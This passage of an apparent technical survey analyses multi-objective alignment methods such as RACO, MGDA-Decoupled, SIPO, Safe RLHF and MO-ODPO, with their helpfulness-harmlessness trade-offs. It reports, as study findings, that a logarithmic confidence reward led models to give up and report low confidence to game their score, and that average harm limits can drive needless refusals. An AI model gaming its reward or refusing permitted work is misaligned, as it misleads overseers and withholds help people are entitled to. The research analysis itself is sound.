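The first trial used Reddit posts, each with two candidate summaries and a human judgement of which was better. The researchers added a second objective, conciseness, under which the shorter summary always wins. In 60% of the pairs (the reversed pairs), people had judged the longer summary better. The researchers trained all the parameters of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this dataset.

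RACO was compared with two other methods that need no reward model. One is the weighted DPO loss, which is RACO with c = 0. The other is AMoPO, a 2025 method that also needs no reference model and balances the objectives according to the model's confidence in its outputs.

To measure progress, they held out 2,000 pairs and computed a validation margin for each objective:

mᵢ = average of σ(log π(yᵢ⁺ | x) − log π(yᵢ⁻ | x)),

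where yᵢ⁺ is the summary that objective i prefers. Unlike the margin in the DPO loss, this one leaves out the reference model and always lies between 0 and 1.

At quality weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted loss and AMoPO generally improved the objective with the higher weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. On Llama with a quality weight of 0.8, for example, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Across five weight settings, RACO had the outermost front on both models.

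### Why both margins can rise

If the quality margin for a reversed pair is σ(z), the conciseness margin is σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so no training method can raise both on that pair.

Let ρ be the share of reversed pairs, R the average quality margin on them, and A the average margin on the agreeing pairs, which is the same for both objectives. Then

m_qual = ρR + (1 − ρ)A

m_conc = ρ(1 − R) + (1 − ρ)A

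The sum of the two margins is ρ + 2(1 − ρ)A, and their difference is ρ(2R − 1). If 60% of the held-out pairs are reversed, the sum is 0.6 + 0.8A. The sum then depends only on how well the model ranks the agreeing pairs, where one summary is both better and shorter, so both margins can rise together only if the model ranks those pairs better.

Suppose both margins start at 0.50. One method raises both to 0.58, and another raises quality to 0.66 while conciseness stays at 0.50. The margins sum to 1.16 in both cases, so both methods have raised A from 0.50 to 0.70 and learned equally well from the agreeing pairs. The first looks like the better compromise because the second has also moved R from 0.50 to 0.63, in favour of quality.

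RACO's improvement on both objectives therefore isn't enough to show that it learned more. Its outer front is better evidence, because a point further out with the same difference between the margins has a higher sum, and so a higher A.

The weighted loss behaved as DPO normally does with contradictory data. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) describes how, when one dataset contains the same pair in both orders, the loss terms partly cancel and the model shifts towards the majority's preference. With the weighted loss, the model shifts towards the preference of the objective with the higher weight.

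### How RACO favours agreeing pairs

RACO's update probably explains the higher A. In the earlier notation, the agreeing pairs contribute p and the reversed pairs contribute q, so at the start of training g₁ = p + q for quality and g₂ = p − q for conciseness. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the gradient of the weighted loss is p + 0.6q.

If the pairs' gradients are equally long and perpendicular, and 60% of the pairs are reversed, RACO with c = 0.4 puts all its correction on conciseness. Its update is then

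d = 0.80g₁ + 0.51g₂ = 1.31p + 0.29q.

Under RACO, the agreeing pairs count 31% more than under the weighted loss, and the reversed pairs count about half as much. RACO also effectively changes the user's weights to 0.61 and 0.39. At equal weights, the update is 1.4p. Adam, the default optimiser in the software library the researchers used, would cancel most of the extra length.

A weighted DPO loss could produce the same first step without separate gradients by multiplying the agreeing pairs' losses by 1.31 and the reversed pairs' losses by 0.48. The trial did not include this baseline, so RACO's gain may come from this reweighting rather than from any other feature of its search for a correction.

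Summary length may also cause real interference between pairs. Most of the better summaries are longer, so training mainly on quality can teach the model to favour length. That works against the agreeing pairs, where the better summary is shorter. Reducing the influence of the reversed pairs would limit this problem. Separate margins for the two kinds of pair would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report them.

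The validation margins also measure how a model ranks existing summaries rather than the quality of the ones it writes. In a second task, separate judge models scored new summaries of 2,000 posts for quality and for faithfulness to the post. RACO again had the better front on both language models, with its largest advantage at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. This supports the claim that its benefit extends to the model's own writing, though the scores come from automatic judges.

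### Helpfulness and harmlessness

For the safety trial on BeaverTails, the researchers trained the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. They first used examples from the same dataset to teach the base models to answer questions. Reward models released with the BeaverTails project then scored the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. RACO had a better trade-off between the two objectives on all four models, and it was the only method that consistently improved both on Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct.

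GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's responses with those of each baseline. It was told to consider both objectives but put harmlessness first. Each cell in the next table gives RACO's win rates against the weighted loss and AMoPO, with the lower rate first.

| Model | c | Helpfulness weight 0.5 | Helpfulness weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.4 | 50.6%, 59.0% | 53.0%, 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.8 | 49.4%, 64.5% | 53.6%, 54.2% |
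| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | 0.7 | 47.0%, 48.8% | 54.8%, 63.9% |
| Gemma3-4B-Base | 0.8 | 59.0%, 71.1% | 70.5%, 76.5% |

At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, RACO won 63.9% and 78.9% of its comparisons against the two baselines on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It lost to both on Gemma3-4B-Instruct, winning 45.8% and 47.6%, and to one of them on Qwen3-4B-Base, winning 43.4%.

The win rates are all multiples of 1/166 to within rounding, which would be consistent with 83 prompts and each tie counted as half a win. With so few prompts, a rate would have to exceed about 61% to be clearly above one half. Six of the 16 rates in the table are above that threshold, and three of those are for Gemma3-4B-Base.

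The rates are also hard to interpret as evidence of a better trade-off, because the judge puts harmlessness first. A method that shifts the user's weights towards the middle makes responses more harmless when the user favours helpfulness, so the judge would rate it higher. When the user favours harmlessness, the same shift makes responses less harmless, and the judge would rate it lower.

RACO produces such a shift. Under the earlier assumptions about pair gradients, and with 53.83% of BeaverTails pairs reversed, a correction size of c = 0.7 turns weights of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.80 and 0.77, which are almost equal. The Gemma3-4B-Instruct runs used this value of c, and their win rates follow the expected pattern, with rates above one half at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and below one half at 0.2. The researchers also observe that at high harmlessness weights RACO scores slightly lower on harmlessness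 and much higher on helpfulness. The shift doesn't explain the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where RACO did well at both ends of the weight range.

One of the paper's sample conversations shows the difference at a helpfulness weight of 0.8. A user says they plan to break an annoying man's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model praises the plan. The model trained on the weighted loss advises against it, but then suggests that the man may not know how to maintain his brakes. RACO's model tells the user not to do it, says it is illegal and recommends talking to the man. A model trained on the weighted loss with a higher harmlessness weight might give a similar answer, so a fair comparison would match the models on their actual helpfulness rather than on the chosen weights.

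### Whether the baselines had the same tuning

The researchers tuned c for each model family and chose 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction models, 0.7 for Gemma's and 0.8 for both base models. They used the library's defaults for the other settings with every method, and they don't report searching over the baselines' learning rate or β.

The search matters because c changes both the balance between the objectives and the length of the step. RACO multiplies the weighted loss's step by 1 + c on an agreeing pair alone and by 1 − c on a reversed pair alone. The ratio of these multipliers is 2.3 at c = 0.4 and 9 at c = 0.8. The weighted loss had no equivalent setting to adjust.

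In a smaller test on Qwen3 summaries, values of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 gave similar margins, which suggests that results don't depend on fine adjustments. The higher values gave slightly better quality and longer summaries. The test doesn't show how 0.4 would work on a base model, or how the weighted loss would perform with a tuned learning rate. Default settings may suit AMoPO even less, since its loss has no reference model.

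Unlike many of the earlier multi-task comparisons, the RACO trial varied the weights, but not the learning rate or training time. The paper reports no repeat runs, so we don't know how much the fronts would differ by chance.

### MGDA with gradients divided by losses

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, address MGDA's tendency to favour objectives with short gradients. Their method chooses non-negative weights αᵢ that add up to one and minimise

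‖Σ αᵢ gᵢ/Lᵢ‖,

where Lᵢ is the loss of objective i. It then applies these weights to the original gradients: d = Σ αᵢgᵢ. An objective with a high loss and a short gradient gets a large weight. If the lowest possible loss is zero, Lᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ is a rough estimate of the distance to that objective's optimum, so the method favours objectives that seem far from theirs.

The researchers demonstrated the idea with two parameters and two losses that share an optimum at (0, 1). The first loss is shaped like a bowl, and the second like a steep valley that follows a circle. At the starting point (0.8, −0.2), the losses are 2.08 and 2.16, but the second gradient is about eight times as long as the first, and the two gradients point about 138 degrees apart. They ran each rule with Adam at the same learning rate and counted the steps until the parameters came within 0.01 of the optimum.

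| Rule | Steps |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| MGDA-Normalised: gradients rescaled to length 1 | 319 |
| GroupDRO: higher weights for higher losses | 823 |
| Equal weights | 1,201 |
| MGDA | Stalled |

MGDA stalls on the circle because the second objective's gradient vanishes there, so the shortest mixture of the gradients gives almost all the weight to that objective, which is already satisfied. Equal weights reach the optimum, but the large gradient first pulls the parameters to the circle, and they then move slowly along it.

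A better update rule clearly saved time here, but the two losses share an optimum, so neither has to be traded off against the other. The same is true for agreeing pairs but not for reversed ones. Testing several learning rates would also show how much of the delay under equal weights comes from the one rate that was tried.

Dividing by the losses also removes MGDA's guarantee that no objective gets worse. With two conflicting objectives, let s be the ratio of ‖g₂‖/L₂ to ‖g₁‖/L₁, and let k = −cos φ as before. The relative contribution of the two gradients to the update is

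R = (L₂/L₁) · (1 + ks)/(s + k).

The second factor is always within the range that improves both objectives, from k to 1/k, but the ratio of the losses can move R outside it. For example, when the cosine is −0.8, both objectives improve only if R is between 0.8 and 1.25. If the losses are 0.4 and 0.6, and the gradients' lengths are in the same proportion, R is 1.5 and objective 1 gets worse.

MGDA-Decoupled is the same as ordinary MGDA when the losses are equal. In DPO, every loss starts at ln 2, about 0.69, because the model still equals its reference. The two methods therefore start out the same and differ only once the losses become unequal.

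### Four objectives from UltraFeedback

Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Every response has ratings from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but none for safety. For each objective, they formed DPO pairs from any two responses with different ratings. They trained Gemma-2-2b-it, with 2.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for one pass through the largest of the resulting datasets.

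GPT-4o then compared each model's responses with the best-rated responses in the dataset. The next table gives the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Method | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| One DPO loss on summed ratings | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| GroupDRO | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 14.4 | −60.1 |
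| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled improved on the starting model by 2.3 points before rounding, and it was the only method with a statistically significant overall gain. On Qwen, every method improved significantly, and MGDA-Decoupled improved the most, by 4.7 points.

Its lead over equal weights was only 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen. The significance tests compare each method with the starting model, not with equal weights. On Gemma, GroupDRO's gain of 1.5 points over the starting model wasn't significant, so a lead of 1.2 probably wouldn't be either.

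The results for the separate objectives are even closer.

| Objective | Gemma, equal weights | Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 5.9 | 6.6 | −53.4 | −52.0 |
| Honesty | 5.2 | 5.6 | −44.5 | −43.7 |
| Helpfulness | 19.1 | 19.4 | −57.4 | −57.1 |
| Truthfulness | 11.9 | 12.2 | −51.7 | −51.4 |

For helpfulness on Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled won 56.5% of comparisons and equal weights won 56.3%. MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four objectives with both models, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues take as a sign that it came closer to the Pareto front. The consistency is some evidence for this, but the four judgements aren't independent because they concern the same responses. A generally better model would also win on all four, whatever had improved it. The other methods ranked differently on the two models. MGDA-Normalised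 made the smallest gain on Gemma but beat MGDA-Decoupled on three of the four objectives on Qwen.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues give several reasons for the small differences. The starting models were already well trained, and before any DPO, Gemma beat the dataset's best responses more often than it lost to them. Some objectives, such as honesty and truthfulness, overlap. They set β to 0.5 because lower values made training unstable, and they suggest the stronger pull towards the reference model may have reduced conflict. They expect larger gains with objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but they didn't test that pair.

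The batching may also matter, because each objective had its own dataset and supplied its own batch at every step. A pair that two objectives rank in opposite order would therefore rarely enter both gradients at once, and sampling noise would bring the measured cosines closer to zero. If the gradients are perpendicular, there is no conflict to resolve, and MGDA-Decoupled only balances gradient lengths and losses, giving each objective a weight proportional to (Lᵢ/‖gᵢ‖)². Objectives with the same kind of loss and overlapping data probably have similar ratios of loss to gradient length, which would keep the weights nearly equal.

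The trial reports neither the gradient cosines nor the share of reversed pairs. It also did not include plain MGDA, so it can't show whether dividing by the losses improved on MGDA in a language model as it did in the two-parameter example. The extra computation was negligible with four objectives.

### Gradients without a conflict

*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) reports a negative result for PCGrad in DPO. Rao and Rachuri trained the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates images. One DPO loss used 1,300 pairs of text answers, and the other used 288 pairs of images. The two objectives scored different outputs, so there were no reversed pairs, and any conflict had to come from the shared weights.

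The gradients had almost no conflict for these methods to remove. On the larger model, the average cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.0001 over 200 batches of one pair each. Batches this small are noisy, and even two batches from the same task had an average cosine of only 0.040 for text answers and 0.006 for images. Correcting for this noise with the earlier formula gives a true cosine of about −0.01, so the gradients are still close to perpendicular.

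The larger problem was that the image gradient was about 14 times as long as the text gradient, mainly because every image has 576 tokens and a typical answer has 30 to 100. The cosine between the two gradients was negative in 47.5% of batches, but at a cosine of −0.003, PCGrad's projection removes a component only 0.3% as long as the gradient, and it does not correct the imbalance in length.

Training on text answers alone raised the score for image questions by 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 6. Adding the image objective with equal weights eliminated that gain, and PCGrad didn't restore it. Three ways of balancing the gradients' lengths gave gains of 0.01 to 0.04, none of them statistically significant. One of the three fixed the text weight at 0.93, which worked about as well as recomputing the weight during training.

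No method improved the images, and neither did training on the image pairs alone. The image loss stayed at about ln 2, so the model never learned to tell the preferred images from the rejected ones. The large image gradients therefore added mostly noise, and no way of combining them with the text gradients could teach the model that distinction.

### Where the gains have to come from

MGDA-Decoupled treats a reversed pair differently from PCGrad and MGDA, which don't change it at all. Let m be the DPO margin in favour of objective 1. The two losses are L₁ = −log σ(βm) and L₂ = −log σ(−βm), and L₁ − L₂ equals −βm. Putting them into the method's formula gives the update

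d = −β²m∇m / [L₁/σ(−βm) + L₂/σ(βm)].

The denominator is always positive, so the update moves the margin back to zero, where an equally weighted loss also stops. Near zero, MGDA-Decoupled moves about 1.4 times as fast as the average of the two gradients. On a single reversed pair, RACO also ends at the same margin as its weighted loss, but gets there more slowly.

A method can still improve by learning more from the agreeing pairs. The summarization trial gives some evidence that RACO does this, since its front lies farther out, which requires a higher A. The evidence from UltraFeedback is much weaker, because MGDA-Decoupled's small lead could come from agreeing pairs, from pairs that only some objectives rank, or from chance.

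A more direct test would report R and A separately during training. It would compare each method with a weighted loss that was tuned over the same learning rates and could give the agreeing pairs extra weight. If that loss reached the same A at the same R, the separate gradients would have added nothing.

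## What helps when the conflict is in the response?

No update rule can satisfy both objectives on a reversed pair, but the model can satisfy both if it learns to give a third response that beats both members of the pair. If no such response exists, the developer has to decide how much of one objective to give up for the other. Supplying better responses adds good options, while limiting harm or choosing weights only chooses among the existing trade-offs.

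### Writing a better response

Li and colleagues, who counted the reversed pairs in BeaverTails, also developed a way to replace them. Suppose response a is more helpful than b, but b is more harmless. Their method, SIPO (self-improvement towards Pareto optimality), looks for a response c that beats both on both objectives:

1. Train a separate DPO model for each objective.
2. Mix the models' logits with various weights to write new responses to the prompt.
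3. Have the models review each new response and rewrite it.
4. Score the results with the DPO models and with blends of them, and keep a response only if every score is higher than those of a and b.
5. Fine-tune the models on the pairs (c, a) and (c, b), preferring c in both.

Both objectives now prefer the same response, so the new pairs aren't reversed. The method also avoids a problem in reinforcement learning, where the gradient towards a rare third response, c, almost disappears. If every response has its own logit, the DPO gradient on (c, a) raises c's logit by βσ(−βm) and lowers a's by the same amount, however rare c is.

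SIPO produced 2,102 accepted responses from 2,500 reversed pairs in BeaverTails. Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 in the helpfulness reward and 3.0 in the harmlessness reward. SIPO brought no improvement when they used pairs that weren't reversed, which suggests that the gains come from resolving disagreements.

However, the accepted responses were not always better on both objectives. Separate reward models rated them much more harmless than the harmless originals, but 0.4 points less helpful on average than the helpful ones. On HelpSteer, the new responses beat the originals on both correctness and verbosity. The filter may partly explain the difference. Its scoring formula uses a response's log-probability under each DPO model but leaves out the reference model, whose probabilities differ between responses. If the code follows this formula, the filter favours more probable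 responses, such as short ones.

One of the paper's examples shows how small a rewrite can be. The prompt asks what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having children. The rewritten response first defends people's right to make their own reproductive choices, then repeats most of the original proposals, including tax credits for people who delay having children.

SIPO found no acceptable response for about 16% of the BeaverTails pairs. These failures don't show whether a better response is impossible or the model couldn't write one. Li and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters and a single round of rewriting, so a stronger model might succeed more often. But for some dual-use requests, there may be no response that is best on both objectives, and rewriting can't remove that trade-off.

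Discarding the reversed pairs is simpler than replacing them, but it can make the model worse. Vu and colleagues tested this in a method that chooses which pairs to label on a fixed budget. Excluding reversed pairs and using the budget on other pairs lowered the average reward in all nine settings.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses the reward to encourage better responses, penalising unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and giving credit for indirect help, such as a safe alternative. In the lock-picking example, advice to call a locksmith would earn some of that credit. The paper reports that models trained this way were safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful than models trained to refuse. The reward can make a trade-off milder, but partly by changing what counts as helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a smaller change, keeping the boundary between answering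 and refusing but steering refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Giving each objective its own part of the response

Some responses have separate parts that can each be scored on a different objective. GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a reward meant for one part also affects the others. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) instead compute an advantage for each block of text and apply it only to that block's tokens.

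They trained models to solve a mathematics problem and then state their confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. Let s be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward s trains the solution block, and the reward −(q − s)² trains the confidence block. Like Du and colleagues' separate rewards for reasoning and tool calls, this split restores much of the structure of separate task heads. The gradients can conflict only through the shared weights.

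The separation is only partial because the right level of confidence depends on the solution that precedes it. Suppose the model samples four responses. Two are correct, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and two are wrong, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.4. The confidence rewards are −0.01, −0.04, −0.36 and −0.16. Their average is −0.14, so the last response has a slightly negative advantage and training would discourage it, even though a confidence of 0.4 is better than 0.6 for a wrong solution. Pavlenko and colleagues therefore compare correct solutions only with correct ones and wrong solutions only with wrong ones, which gives the last response an advantage of 0.10.

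The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH500, a set of math problems. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. RLCR, an earlier method, adds the two rewards and applies the total to all tokens.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 68.7% | 0.059 |
| Blocks, compared within the same outcome | 67.9% | 0.030 |
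| Blocks, compared with the whole group | 66.4% | 0.069 |
| Blocks, no comparison | 66.1% | 0.099 |

Separate blocks halved the calibration error only when used with the comparison by outcome, and accuracy fell slightly. On harder competition problems, however, a 7-billion-parameter model had a higher calibration error with blocks (0.126) than with RLCR (0.092).

The blocks made a larger difference when Pavlenko and colleagues replaced the squared error with a logarithmic reward, which is log q for a correct solution and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Adding this reward to the correctness reward often led the model to refuse to answer and report very low confidence.

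The formulas explain why. A model that gives up and reports zero confidence scores 0. If it tries a problem that it solves with probability p, and honestly reports q = p, its average score is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. Giving up therefore pays on all but the easier problems. With the squared error, the average score for an honest attempt is p², which is never negative. Separate blocks remove the incentive to give up because the confidence reward no longer trains the solution. With the logarithmic reward and separate blocks, the 7-billion-parameter base model reached 76.7% accuracy on MATH500.

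Pavlenko and colleagues assume that the boundaries between blocks are known, and they tested only mathematics. Helpfulness and safety are harder to separate. In an answer about locks, a warning about burglary could form its own block, but the instructions that help a locked-out user would also help a burglar.

### Setting a limit on harm

Where a trade-off remains, the developer can state a priority. In *Safe RLHF*, a reward model gives each response a helpfulness score r, and a cost model gives it a harm score c, which is positive for harmful responses. Training then aims to

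maximise the average of r(x, y) while keeping the average of c(x, y) at or below τ.

The developer chooses the limit τ. The researchers enforce it by training the model on r − λc, where the weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the cost is below it.

Each update is therefore a step on a weighted sum of the objectives. If an unrestricted model trained with a KL penalty can get below the limit, some fixed λ has the same optimum, because the Pareto front is convex. The limit's practical advantage is that an acceptable level of harm may be easier to judge than a weight. Like ORPG's one-sided projection, the limit gives one objective priority, but it also sets how far that priority goes.

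The researchers trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new preference labels each time and adding red-teaming prompts after the first round. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The model also became more helpful, gaining 364 Elo points in human comparisons. These gains include the effect of the new data, so they don't isolate that of the limit.

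*Safe RLHF* also makes a more direct comparison, with models trained on r − νc using seven fixed values of ν between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest values improved one objective at the expense of the other. The models with ν = 1 and ν = 2 improved both, but by less than the model trained with a changing λ. The difference could come from changing λ during training, or a fixed weight that wasn't tested might have done as well.

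The limit applies to an average, so a model can meet it while still giving some harmful responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the responses to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second response is harmful. An average limit can also lead to needless refusals, because an extremely cautious answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another.

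Once the average cost is below the limit, λ falls and training puts less pressure on safety. *Safe RLHF* reports this in its third round, when training mostly maintained the existing harmlessness, and describes it as an advantage because it avoids excessive caution. But Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and found that further training with the average limit didn't make it safer.

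Peng and colleagues replace c with max(c, 0), so a very safe response can't offset a harmful one. In their two-prompt example, the costs become 0 and 5. Training with this cost reduced the number of unsafe responses from the same starting model. But refusing a harmless question still has no cost, so only the helpfulness reward discourages it.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) addresses needless refusals by requiring the probability of refusing to be high for every unsafe prompt and low for every safe one. Its evaluation counts a response as a refusal if it opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The method needs prompts already sorted into safe and unsafe, but a dual-use request doesn't fit clearly into either group.

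### Making the weights an input

A developer who doesn't want to commit to one compromise between objectives can train a model to offer several. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) do this by putting each objective's weight in the prompt. Their method, MO-ODPO, picks random weights at each training step, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and adds them before the user's question. The model writes two responses, and reward models score both on each objective. The response with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair.

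When the prompt includes the weights, the model can prefer response a at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and response b at 0.2 and 0.8. This no longer requires opposite outputs from the same input, because the two prompts differ. The weights in the prompt therefore partly serve the same purpose as separate task heads. Any remaining interference between the settings comes from the shared parameters. At each setting, the model still faces the same trade-off as a model trained only for those weights.

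Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts, and tested each at 11 weight settings. MO-ODPO had a better front than three of the four other methods. The fourth, which trains one model per objective and averages their parameters, scored higher on individual objectives but had a worse trade-off between them. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared responses on both objectives, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than the other methods'.

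One test prompt asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, MO-ODPO's response advises against it and lists the risks. With a weight of 0.2, its response refuses and mentions fines and prison. At 0.8, the response from a rival method that also puts the weights in the prompt suggests writing a fake CV. On this prompt, MO-ODPO's weights changed how much the response explained, but not whether it helped with the fraud.

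The control doesn't always work smoothly. When training on HH-RLHF used mostly extreme weights, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless, but not to balance the two. On summaries, using mostly balanced weights made the responses cluster around a single compromise. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weights guide the model's behaviour but don't guarantee it.

Only some pairs of objectives need such a control. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) used a two-objective version of DPO to train a model at several weights for each of several pairs. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on HelpSteer, where people rated the responses. Helpfulness was always the first objective.

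| Second objective | Reversed pairs | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | 20.2% | Two of five |
| Longer answers | 22.6% | Only a helpfulness weight of 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | 77.4% | None |

The share of reversed pairs predicted the outcome well here, but not on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Between 16% and 19% of those pairs were reversed, yet no weight improved both objectives, partly because the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers. Limiting repetition during generation raised the scores on both objectives by 0.10 to 0.15. A measured trade-off can therefore come from a flaw in the generated text that is largely unrelated to the objectives.

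Tsoi and Dönmez also tried to handle new weights without more training, either by using the nearest trained model or by blending the parameters of two neighbouring models. Both methods helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained at the new weight.

### Choosing a point in the trade-off

Suppose two developers train the same model on the same lock-picking prompts with the same reward models. One accepts that a few burglaries will become easier if many locked-out people get help, and the other doesn't. Both compute the same gradients, so PCGrad gives both developers the same updates, and so does MGDA. No rule that uses only those gradients can give each developer the model they want, because the gradients contain no information about which harms are acceptable.

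The rules still end up at some point in the trade-off. PCGrad and MGDA leave a reversed pair at its starting margin, and CAGrad puts it at the midpoint, but neither position reflects a judgement about the people affected.

A limit on harm makes that judgement explicit, but someone still has to choose the limit. In *Safe RLHF*, the cost model's zero point comes from crowdworkers, who label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) constrains helpfulness instead, requiring the trained model to close 70% of the gap between the reference model's helpfulness reward and that of a policy used as an upper benchmark. The preference labels don't determine what that percentage should be.

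Later methods make limits stricter but don't determine where to set them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires the model to meet the safety limit with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

When the weights are set in the prompt, whoever controls the prompt makes the decision. If users can set them, a burglar can ask for maximum helpfulness as easily as a locked-out tenant can. If only the developer can set them, the developer again has to choose for both of them.

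Even the amount of conflict can depend on such a choice. In Tsoi and Dönmez's table, the rows for longer and shorter answers use the same response pairs, with the second objective's preferences reversed. Switching the preference from longer to shorter answers raises the share of pairs on which the two objectives disagree from 22.6% to 77.4%, before any training.
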